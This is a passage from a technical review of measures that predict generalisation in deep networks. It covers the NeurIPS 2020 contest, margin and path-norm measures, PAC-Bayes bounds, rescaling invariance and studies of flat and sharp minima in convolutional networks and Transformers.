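Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, set out the rules of the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning contest. Participants submitted a program that received a trained network and its training images and returned one number, meant to be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The program had no access to the test images and could take about five minutes per network on average. The organisers removed dropout layers and did not reveal the optimiser, but a program could still determine the network's depth and width.

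The networks came in eight sets: two public sets for trying out ideas, two hidden sets for a running leaderboard, and four hidden sets that decided the result. All the networks were convolutional and fitted their training images almost perfectly. Networks with the same architecture and regularisation could still differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy. Three of the four deciding sets included data augmentation, which the 2019 study had left out.

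The organisers ranked the entries by conditional mutual information, averaged over the sets, so a measure could score well even if its correlation with generalisation was the opposite of the one predicted.

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry. It multiplies two numbers. One is based on the Davies-Bouldin index, which shows how tightly the network's internal activations cluster by class. For two classes i and j,

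ratio = (scatter of i + scatter of j) / distance between their centres

where the scatter is the typical distance of a class's activations from their centre. If two classes have scatters of 1 and 2 and their centres are 6 apart, the ratio is 0.5. A low ratio means compact, well-separated classes. The standard index uses only the worst ratio for each class, but Natekar and Sharma usually got better results by averaging over all the other classes. They used activations from the first layer because the networks had different architectures.

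The other number is an error rate on blended images. Take two training images of the same class and average them pixel by pixel:

new image = ½ × image 1 + ½ × image 2

A network should classify a blend of two frog images as a frog. The networks classified almost all of the original images correctly, so their training errors couldn't distinguish them, but their errors on blends could. Blends can also reveal that a network has memorised random labels, because the midpoint between an image of a frog and an image of a truck mislabelled as a frog may well fall outside the region that the network assigns to frogs.

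This second number comes from testing the network's answers on artificial new images, much as a test set does with real ones, so it is not really a structural measure. On the public SVHN networks it scored 22.8 out of 100 by itself, compared with 8.0 for the clustering index and 32.1 for the product of the two. More of the winning entry's success on these networks seems to come from the test on artificial images than from the structure of the activations.

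### Margins as distances

Natekar and Sharma also tested margin measures. The output margin γ had done poorly in the 2019 study, with an overall tau of about 0.12 in magnitude. The sign differs between that paper's tables, although the text associates larger margins with smaller gaps. The stopping rule is a likely reason for the weak result. The loss depends on how far the correct logit exceeds the others, so training all networks to the same loss also makes their margins similar.

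An output margin is a difference between logits, not a distance between an image and the boundary where the predicted class changes. Dividing by the gradient gives an approximate distance:

distance ≈ ( z_i − z_j ) / ‖ gradient of z_i − gradient of z_j ‖

Here z_i and z_j are the logits of two classes, and the gradients describe how the logits change with the pixels or the activations of an inner layer. If the logits differ by 2 and their difference changes by 4 per unit of input, the boundary is about 0.5 units away. Multiplying all logits by ten also multiplies the gradients by ten, so the distance stays the same. This is an advantage over sensitivity measures such as the Jacobian norm, which change when a network merely becomes more confident.

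Natekar and Sharma averaged such distances over training images, and also over blended images and over images with changed contrast, flips and zoom. On the public SVHN networks, the score rose from 40.0 for ordinary images to 47.3 for blends. The winning measure compares with the two best margin measures as follows:

| Set of networks | Winning measure | Margin, blended images | Margin, altered images |
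|---|---|---|---|
| Public: CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Public: SVHN | 32.1 | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| Leaderboard: CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 31.8 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| Leaderboard: CINIC-10, without it | 15.9 | 34.6 | 22.8 |
| Final: Oxford Flowers | 44.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Final: Oxford Pets | 12.6 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Final: Fashion-MNIST | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Final: CIFAR-10 | 25.9 | 20.8 | 15.3 |

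The winning measure averaged 22.9 over the four final sets, and the margin on blended images averaged 13.9. If the two directions of change are equally common, a score of 9.2 means that the measure and generalisation rank the networks in the same order in roughly 68% of pairs, and a score of 44.0 means that they do so in roughly 87%.

Before the final round, however, both margin measures had beaten the winning measure on every set. The winning measure's lead in the final round also came mostly from Oxford Flowers, a collection with 102 classes. Without that set, the averages would have been 15.9 and 14.7. The contest had so few sets of networks that it is only weak evidence that the winning measure is better in general.

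Scores depended heavily on which networks were compared. The winning measure scored zero on one set of CIFAR-10 networks and 25.9 on the other. The images came from the same collection, but the networks differed in architecture and use of augmentation. Natekar and Sharma raised the clustering index's score on the public CIFAR-10 networks from 1.8 to 25.2 by measuring clustering at a different layer. But they could compare these variants with the public networks' known generalisation gaps, so the higher score may partly reflect the search for a good layer.

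Sharpness did not stand out either. A version taken from the 2019 study scored 1.8 on the public CIFAR-10 networks and 15.9 on SVHN, where the margin measures scored much higher.

### From small classifiers to Transformers

Jiang and colleagues caution that they studied only convolutional networks for image classification, with architectures smaller than those in commercial use. The other two comparisons have similar limits. In all three, the images were at most 32 pixels wide, and the networks were trained until they fitted almost every image. Most large language models are not trained to fit their data this closely.

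Andreeva and colleagues' grid of vision Transformers, described in the previous section, extends this kind of test to networks closer to current architectures. But the grid varied only the learning rate and the batch size, so it cannot show whether a measure would still work when depth or width changes. Changes in depth caused some of the worst failures among the convolutional networks.

Neither Dziugaite and colleagues nor the contest organisers included skip connections, which every Transformer block has. Dziugaite and colleagues left them out because it was unclear whether many of the bounds would apply. For the spectral bound, suppose a block calculates x + f(x) and f amplifies changes by at most 0.5. The whole block can then amplify them by up to 1.5. Over 20 such blocks, multiplying the values for f alone gives about one in a million, while the correct upper limit is about 3,300. Anyone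 testing such a measure on language models first has to decide how to include the skip connections, and that choice could change the measure's scores as much as rebalancing changed those of the Frobenius norms.

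## Can a measure change while the network's performance does not?

A measure that explains generalisation should stay roughly constant when generalisation does. The comparisons in the last section barely test this, and Dziugaite and colleagues dropped pairs of networks whose generalisation gaps were almost equal. One way to test it is to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. Another is to train the network slightly differently and check that its test error hardly changes. Many measures change enormously in both tests.

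### One layer up, the next layer down

Take a network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output:

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x)

Set both weights to 1, then multiply w₁ by 10 and divide w₂ by 10. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, so its output is now ten times larger, and the smaller w₂ exactly cancels the increase. The function is the same for every x, but two common measures are not:

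| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared norm of the weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Curvature of the loss | 2 | 100.01 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |

The curvature here is for a single training example with x = 1 and a correct output of 1. Half the squared error is ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², which is zero for both settings. Its second derivative is w₂² with respect to w₁ and w₁² with respect to w₂. Their sum is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and a high trace means a sharp minimum.

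*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the loss of a ReLU network has any curvature at a minimum, rescaling the layers can make that curvature arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. It also shows that defining flatness as the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low cannot distinguish between networks, because the layers can be rescaled without limit and the volume is therefore infinite for every minimum.

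Their argument also applies to the inputs. Suppose someone converts pixel values from a scale of 0 to 255 to a scale of 0 to 1 and multiplies the first layer's weights by 255 to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but every derivative with respect to a pixel is 255 times larger. Jacobian norms are therefore comparable only between networks whose inputs are on the same scale. PAC-Bayes bounds have a similar problem because they compare distributions over weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that rescaling a ReLU network can change such a bound arbitrarily, and proposes calculating it in a form that rescaling does not affect.

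These arguments show that a measure can change while performance does not, but multiplying a layer by 10 is not part of ordinary training. The norm or the curvature may still correlate with generalisation among networks from ordinary training runs, and testing this requires measuring such networks.

The path norm is a good candidate for such a test. It doesn't change in the example, because the only path contains one weight that grew and one that shrank by the same factor. It also had positive scores in the large comparisons.

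### Different training, similar test error

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, changing only the optimiser or the learning rate. They take the square root of the path norm and divide it by the square root of the number of training images. The results were:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grows |
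|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts at about 10^5 | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | About 10^−1 | Changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts at 10^5 to 10^6 | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

Switching from SGD to Adam lowered the path norm about a millionfold, and cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it again by at least the same factor, but test error barely differed between the three setups. Dividing the path norm by the output margin did not remove the differences in the measure.

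Changing the learning rate can also reverse the relationship between the path norm and label noise. Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 images and made a growing share of the labels random, which raises test error. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of random labels grew. With a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose. Those rates differ by a factor of 100, but with Adam a tenfold difference was enough to reverse the trend.

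They suggest an explanation from linear regression. When there are more weights than training examples, many solutions fit perfectly. Suppose training picks the one with the smallest Σ|w_i|^p, for some p between 1 and 2, and a researcher then measures its size with a different norm:

( Σ|w_i|^r )^(1/r)

As the number of examples grows, this norm keeps moving in one direction if r < 2(p − 1) and levels off if r > 2(p − 1). The sum of the absolute weights (r = 1) therefore keeps moving if p = 2 and levels off if p = 1.2. The norm is the same in both cases, but training has reached a different solution. Changing the optimiser of a deep network may have a similar effect on the path norm, though this is only an analogy.

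Measures can also drift after a network has fitted all its training images. With SGD, ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 passes through the data, and the path norm then declined slowly. With Adam at the same learning rate, it took about 114 passes, and the path norm was still rising afterwards. The Frobenius norm of the weights and the distance from initialisation also kept growing with Adam but levelled off with SGD. Zhang and Louis think the cross-entropy loss is probably the cause, because a network can keep reducing it by enlarging its logits even after classifying every training image correctly. Stopping every network at the same loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, should limit this drift.

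### A stable measure that misses the data

One of the better-regarded PAC-Bayes measures was less sensitive to training settings. For n training images, weights w, added noise of size σ and a failure probability δ, it is

√[ ( ‖w‖² / 4σ² + log(n/δ) + 10 ) / n ]

When Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on different datasets, its test error rose from MNIST to FashionMNIST to CIFAR-10 at every training set size, but the PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same value for all three. This might not matter for comparing networks on a single dataset, but a measure that is supposed to explain generalisation should differ between a task that a network learns well and one that it learns badly.

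A test with scrambled images shows both faults at once. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images sorted into two classes, first as they are and then with their pixels independently shuffled, which destroys nearly everything that could carry over to new images:

| Images | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 |
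| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled | SGD | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 |
| Shuffled | Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 | 4.2 |

With both optimisers, both measures are lower for the network that does little better than guessing. On the original images, switching optimisers changes the path norm by a factor of about 17,000 but the test error by 0.6 points.

Zhang and Louis raise a related objection to bounds based on compressing a network, which are among the tightest available. Most of the bound's value came from the compressed network's training error, which is much higher than the original network's. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. A bound can therefore be close to the test error without explaining why the original network's error is low.

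### Growing weights, identical predictions

None of these ResNet experiments keeps the function exactly the same, because two networks with equal test error can still misclassify different images. Zhang and Louis therefore also used a symmetry that arises from normalisation layers, which rescale a network's signals to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights before such a layer by c leaves the function unchanged, because the layer divides the signal by c. The path norm does not change when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate, but here no other weights shrink, so the path norm changes.

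For a network that is fully scale-invariant in this way, f(cθ) = f(θ) for any weights θ and any positive c. The same small change matters less to larger weights, so multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient of the loss by c. A training step must then be c times larger to have the same effect, which requires a learning rate c² times larger.

Now take SGD without momentum, with learning rate η and weight decay λ:

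θ_t = (1 − ηλ) θ_(t−1) − η ∇L(θ_(t−1))

Write a for 1 − ηλ, and define a scaled-up copy of the weights, φ_t = θ_t / a^t. Dividing the equation by a^t and using the rule for the gradient gives

φ_t = φ_(t−1) − η a^(−(2t−1)) ∇L(φ_(t−1))

This describes training with no weight decay and an exponentially growing learning rate. The two runs make identical predictions at every step because φ is only a multiple of θ. Li and Arora (2019) establish the equivalence for SGD with momentum in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*. Zhang and Louis prove a version in which the weight decay also changes over time, which lets them choose how fast the weights grow.

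With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a is 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the scaled-up weights are about 148 times larger than the ordinary ones, and their squared norm is about 22,000 times larger. Measures that multiply the layers' norms together grow much faster. The product of the spectral norms of ten such layers would be 148^10 times larger, or about 5 × 10^21.

Zhang and Louis trained a normalised, fully connected network on MNIST. As they made the weights grow faster, PAC-Bayes measures and path norms rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed near 10%. Because the theory guarantees that the network's function is the same here, this is much better evidence that the measures respond to something irrelevant than the ResNet comparisons are.

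Nobody trains with such extreme schedules, but in normalised networks the size of the weights also depends on ordinary training settings. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) study how the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay and the weight norm interact. In a simplified regression model that they solve exactly, training with a constant learning rate and weight decay does not settle into a stable balance, and the dynamics keep recurring. If large networks behave similarly, their weight norms will depend partly on when training stops.

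### An instability score

To compare measures, Zhang and Louis take pairs of runs whose test errors differ by at most a chosen tolerance, such as one percentage point. For a measure C, they calculate

instability = median of | log C₁ − log C₂ | over these pairs

An instability of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between equally accurate networks. They trained three architectures (Network-in-Network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Each of the six combinations had seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. These are the medians over the six combinations, with a tolerance of one point:

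| Measure | Instability | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.467 | About 10^28 |

Most of this instability does not come from random seeds. Zhang and Louis also calculated the instability between runs with different settings and subtracted the instability between runs that differ only in their seed, which left 0.638 for the PAC-Bayes measure.

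The path norm typically changed by a factor of 2.9, far less than the millionfold changes on FashionMNIST, which came from selected settings. The factor also varied between architectures, and was about 1.3 for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST. Jiang and colleagues used networks resembling Network-in-Network, so the path norm's fairly good results in their grid may not carry over to ResNets.

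A weakness of the score is that it depends on how the measure is written. Squaring a measure doubles its instability, and adding a large constant to it brings the instability close to zero, though neither changes how the measure ranks networks. The enormous value for the product of spectral norms is partly due to the number of layers. If the norm of each of 121 layers grows by half, the average norm also grows by half, but the product grows by a factor of about 2 × 10^21.

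It would also help to know how much each measure varies between networks with *different* test errors. A measure that differs threefold between equally good networks could still be useful if it differed a thousandfold between good and bad ones. Zhang and Louis warn that stability is not enough. The parameter count has a perfect stability score but predicts generalisation poorly.

### Should a measure depend on the optimiser?

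Zhang and Louis discuss the view that a measure's sensitivity to the optimiser is useful. The optimiser, the learning rate and the batch size affect which solution training finds, and some solutions generalise better than others. A measure unaffected by these settings would not reflect differences that practitioners care about.

They agree that a measure should change when the function changes in a way that matters. They object to large changes when the predictions and the test error stay essentially the same. To separate the two cases, they recommend comparing networks at matched points in training, such as when each first reaches 100% training accuracy, or using the scale symmetry. This is reasonable, but it makes the ResNet results less conclusive than they look. The path norm may reflect real differences between the functions that SGD and Adam find, such as in their confidence, that do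 not affect test error on FashionMNIST. Even so, the path norm is useless for comparing networks trained with different optimisers when it differs by a factor of 17,000 for a 0.6-point difference in error.

Another objection is that Zhang and Louis found faults only in crude versions of the measures, and that better versions already exist. These include forms of sharpness that don't change under rescaling, margin measures that use the whole distribution of margins, and distances from the starting weights instead of raw norms. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested several refined versions and still saw trends reverse, as with the path norm divided by the margin. The distance from the starting weights was less stable than the path norm.

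However, their own scores give this objection some support. The magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure, which scales the noise to the size of each weight, typically differed by only 9% between equally accurate networks, compared with 68% for the ordinary version. But it may have been stable simply because it depends mostly on the number of weights, which does not change when only the training settings do. The similar bound that Jiang and colleagues tested tracked the parameter count across depths and widths.

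### Measuring functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis compare these measures with a bound that does not use the trained weights, from Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), *Generalization bounds for deep learning*. The marginal likelihood of the training data, P, is the probability that an untrained network with random weights classifies every training image correctly. P is tiny, but it is much larger for labels that follow a pattern natural to the architecture than for random labels.

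For two classes and n training images, the theorem gives this limit on the true error ε:

−ln(1 − ε) < [ ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training images and, given those images, with probability at least 1 − γ over the choice of function. The function must be drawn at random from those that fit the training data, each with probability proportional to how often random network weights produce it.

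If n = 10,000, δ and γ are both 0.05, and P is e^(−1000), the right-hand side is about 0.102 and the error is below 9.7%. If the labels are instead random and the untrained network is equally likely to produce any labelling, P is 2^(−10,000), the right-hand side is about 0.695, and the limit on the error is 50.1%, almost exactly the error rate of guessing. The bound distinguishes real labels from random ones, which the classical capacity measures could not do for the Inception networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues.

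Rescaling doesn't affect the bound, because all sets of weights that compute the same function count towards that function's probability. Valle-Pérez and Louis also prove that the term comparing the two distributions in a PAC-Bayes bound is never larger for distributions over functions than for the corresponding distributions over weights. Many different weights give the same function, so two very different distributions over weights can produce similar distributions over functions.

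Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate P, because trying random networks until one fits would take too long. They use the fact that the outputs of extremely wide random networks follow a normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process, and estimate its covariance from a sample of random networks. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of training images, which limits the method to roughly 100,000 of them.

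They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, with each dataset reduced to two classes. The bound rose with the share of random labels, generally ranked the datasets correctly once training sets were large enough, and fell with more training data at about the same rate as the real error. It also correlated with test error across architectures, although most of the differences between architectures were small. In the experiment with shuffled digits, Zhang and Louis found that the bound rose from 10.1% to 50.4%. The bound was the same for SGD and Adam.

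That last property is also the bound's main limitation. Because the bound depends only on the architecture and the training data, it has the same value for every trained copy of a network, however well each one generalises. It is therefore not a structural measure in the usual sense and cannot be used to choose between two training runs. The Gaussian-process approximation also assumes infinite width, so it cannot account for the effect of width on generalisation or capture feature learning, in which training reshapes a network's internal signals to suit the data. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and describe the bound as a tool for calibration.

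Strictly, the guarantee applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, not to the one SGD finds. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which SGD found given functions about as often as random draws would. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) is more cautious about the wider theory and concludes that the leading PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only limited connections to either the marginal likelihood or generalisation.

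In *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, Zhang (2025) uses the trained network to calculate a related quantity, the probability that random weights would produce the function that training found. Rescaling does not change this probability, and Zhang reports that it predicts generalisation across architectures and training algorithms. Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest combining their bound with a measure of flatness as another way to account for the optimiser.

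## Do flatter minima generalise better?

Training usually ends near a minimum, a set of weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. The loss rises slowly around a flat minimum and quickly around a sharp one. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that flat minima generalise better. The usual argument is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum. Flatter minima have generalised better in some groups of convolutional networks, but mostly not in Transformers.

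### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, gave the idea its best-known experimental support. Large batches can speed up training, because many processors share each step, but practitioners had noticed that they lower test accuracy. The team trained six networks, once with 256 examples per step and once with 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. They then searched a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. Each weight w could change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), and

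sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − loss) / (1 + loss)

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
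| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch networks were sharper and less accurate in all six cases, although both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly. However, a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose by a factor of nine and accuracy fell by three points.

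Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. A small batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the resulting random steps push the weights out of sharp minima but not flat ones. To test this, they saved a small-batch network after each of 100 passes through the data and continued training every copy with large batches. Copies from early passes ended in sharp minima with low accuracy, while later copies ended in flatter minima with higher accuracy. This fits the explanation, but the later copies had more small-batch training, which might have improved accuracy in some other way.

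Keskar and colleagues' experiments with data augmentation fit less well with the idea that flatter minima generalise better. The deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% test accuracy with large batches and augmentation, compared with 63.1% for its small-batch counterpart. Its sharpness was still 271, about 21 times that of the small-batch network trained without augmentation. Keskar and colleagues conclude that augmentation doesn't remove the sensitivity. But the result also means that a network at a sharp minimum can generalise as well as one at a flat minimum.

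The number of weight updates is a possible confounder. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 196 updates with the small batches and only ten with the large ones. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the accuracy gap to the small number of updates, not to the batch size itself, and reports that adjusting the number of updates can eliminate the gap. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without loss of accuracy. Large batches therefore don't have to reduce accuracy, and too few updates may have caused both the sharpness and the lower accuracy.

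### Average-case, worst-case and adaptive sharpness

Later studies use several definitions of sharpness. With L for the training loss, w for the weights and δ for a change to them,

average-case sharpness = average of L(w + δ) − L(w) over random changes δ

worst-case sharpness = highest L(w + δ) − L(w) over all allowed changes δ

A radius ρ limits how much the weights can change. In standard sharpness, the limit is the same for all weights. In adaptive sharpness, as in the magnitude-aware sharpness of the 2019 comparison, the limit is proportional to the size of each weight, so a radius of 0.002 can mean that each weight changes by at most 0.2%.

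At a minimum, if the changes are very small, only the curvature of the loss matters. Write H_ii for the curvature when weight i alone changes. Then

standard average-case sharpness ≈ ½ ρ² Σ H_ii

adaptive average-case sharpness ≈ ½ ρ² Σ w_i² H_ii

If ρ limits the total length of the change, worst-case sharpness depends instead on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

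The adaptive version solves the rescaling problem described in the last section, where rescaling two weights raised the total curvature from 2 to 100.01 without changing the function. Multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight gives a total of 2 both before rescaling (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) and afterwards (100 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100).

Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a network is in its predictions. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, enlarging the last layer's weights lowers its adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted class. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) therefore also used a normalised version that divides each image's logits by their standard deviation across the classes.

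### Tests on vision and language Transformers

Most earlier evidence came from small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested larger networks, many of them public models that other teams had trained. They compared only networks with the same architecture, because loss surfaces differ between architectures. The table gives Kendall's tau between adaptive worst-case sharpness and test error, at one radius for each set of networks. If flatter networks generalised better, tau would be positive.

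| Networks | What varied | Tau, normalised | Tau, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Vision Transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet | Similar settings | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| 72 versions of CLIP, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, weight decay, augmentation and others | 0.04 | 0.20 |
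| 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, mixup (training on blended images) and a method that seeks flat minima | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Small vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | −0.20 | −0.68 |

Results for the generalisation gap were similar. Changing the definition of sharpness could also reverse the sign of the correlation. For the 56 ImageNet models, average-case sharpness had a tau of 0.46 with normalisation and −0.55 without it. Confidence probably explains part of this reversal, since overconfident networks look flat without a correction for it. But normalisation made the correlation more negative for the models pretrained on the larger dataset, so it isn't a general remedy.

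The BERT models all had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test sentences, which left little variation for any measure to predict. They differed greatly on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with superficial cues that mislead models. In one part of HANS their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%, but the taus there were only −0.09 and −0.24.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for a controlled test of whether the poor results came from the Transformer architecture, the larger datasets, or the fact that large models often don't fit all their training data. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision Transformers and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was weak or negative, another case of Simpson's paradox. The vision Transformers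 showed no strong positive correlation even within groups with the same settings, and some with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness.

The team tried twelve definitions of sharpness with four radii each, but none of the 48 combinations gave a strong overall correlation. The highest tau for the ResNets was 0.30, and every tau for the Transformers was negative. The flattest networks were also not consistently among those that generalised best, so low sharpness was not a sufficient sign of good generalisation.

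### Why the sign changes

In both types of CIFAR-10 network, a higher learning rate went with lower sharpness, especially among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings. Whether flatter networks generalise better therefore depends on whether a higher learning rate helps. It often helps a ResNet trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning CLIP it can damage features that the model learned from a far larger dataset. Among the CLIP models, the flatter ones tended to make more errors on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. Unnormalised sharpness had a tau of −0.51 with errors on ImageNet-R and −0.58 with errors on ImageNet-A.

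Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay also control how noisy training is. A study that varies only these settings and the learning rate is therefore mostly varying the amount of noise. This may help explain why sharpness scored well in the 2019 comparison, which varied several of these settings and left out data augmentation. It can't be the whole explanation, because sharpness also did well there when only depth changed.

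A simple model shows that the right definition can depend on the data. Take a network that predicts Σ β_i x_i, where each coefficient β_i is the product of two weights, and assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. With a suitable adaptive scaling, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |β_i| and worst-case sharpness to the largest |β_i|. Suppose that two solutions fit the training data equally well:

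| Coefficients | Sum (average case) | Largest (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The solution with one large coefficient is flatter on average, and the one with equal coefficients is flatter in the worst case. A low sum is the better sign when only a few inputs matter, and a low maximum is better when all of them matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The average-case measure had a tau of about 0.8 with the test loss, and average-case and worst-case sharpness could rank the networks in opposite orders. Nobody knows which property determines which measure is better for photographs or text.

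### Counting the curved directions

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that researchers should count the directions in which the loss curves instead of adding up the curvature. If h_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and λ is the weight decay setting, their measure is

soft rank = Σ h_i / (h_i + λ)

A direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above λ and almost 0 if it is far below. With λ = 0.1 and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the soft rank is 0.999 + 0.909 + 0.091, or about 2. Raising the highest curvature to 10,000 increases the total curvature about a hundredfold but leaves the soft rank at about 2.

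The measure comes from a theory of the gap in loss. For n training examples, when n is large and λ small,

expected gap ≈ soft rank / n

This requires a calibrated network, meaning one that is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The network's errors and confidence must also be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. For other networks, the formula has an additional factor, roughly the ratio of the network's actual error to its predicted uncertainty. A network that has overfitted makes almost no errors on its training data, so this factor can't be estimated from that data.

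Shoham and colleagues tested the measure on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers and a three-layer convolutional network. They reduced the images to 7 by 7 grey pixels, which makes the smallest network only about 4,200 weights in size, and used 5,000 to 20,000 training images. The measures were computed from the Fisher matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that needs only first derivatives. Their correlations with the generalisation gap were:

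| Measure | Contains weight decay? | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | Yes | 0.84 |
| Log determinant, ½ Σ log(1 + h_i/λ) | Yes | 0.82 |
| Total curvature | No | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | No | 0.08 |

A tau of 0.84 is very high, but weight decay is an obvious confounder. Its coefficient λ varied by a factor of ten million, and a higher λ lowers the soft rank by definition, even if the curvature stays the same. Stronger weight decay can also shrink the generalisation gap directly. Much of the advantage of the measures that contain λ may therefore come from λ itself. Comparing only networks with the same weight decay would show how much the curvature adds.

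The correlation also weakened as overfitting increased. This limits its use for image classifiers, because those in most of the larger comparisons fitted their training data almost perfectly. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since an approximation of the Fisher matrix that needs less of it still gave a tau of 0.78.

### Sharpness and complexity together

PAC-Bayes theory suggests that sharpness is only half of the explanation, because the bounds also contain a term for the complexity of the solution. Jiang and colleagues had tested two fixed formulas that combine sharpness with the size of the weights, with granulated scores of only 0.36 and 0.40. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the formulas were at fault. They kept the two numbers separate and looked only at pairs in which one network is lower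 on both:

contradiction rate = pairs in which that network has the larger gap / all such pairs

The researchers combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. One of the complexity measures, the function norm, is the overall size of a network's logits on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average logit. It depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function doesn't affect it. They trained networks in twelve settings, each with one architecture, optimiser and dataset, and kept 24 to 58 networks per setting, all with a training loss of 0.01 or less. Within a setting, the networks differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum.

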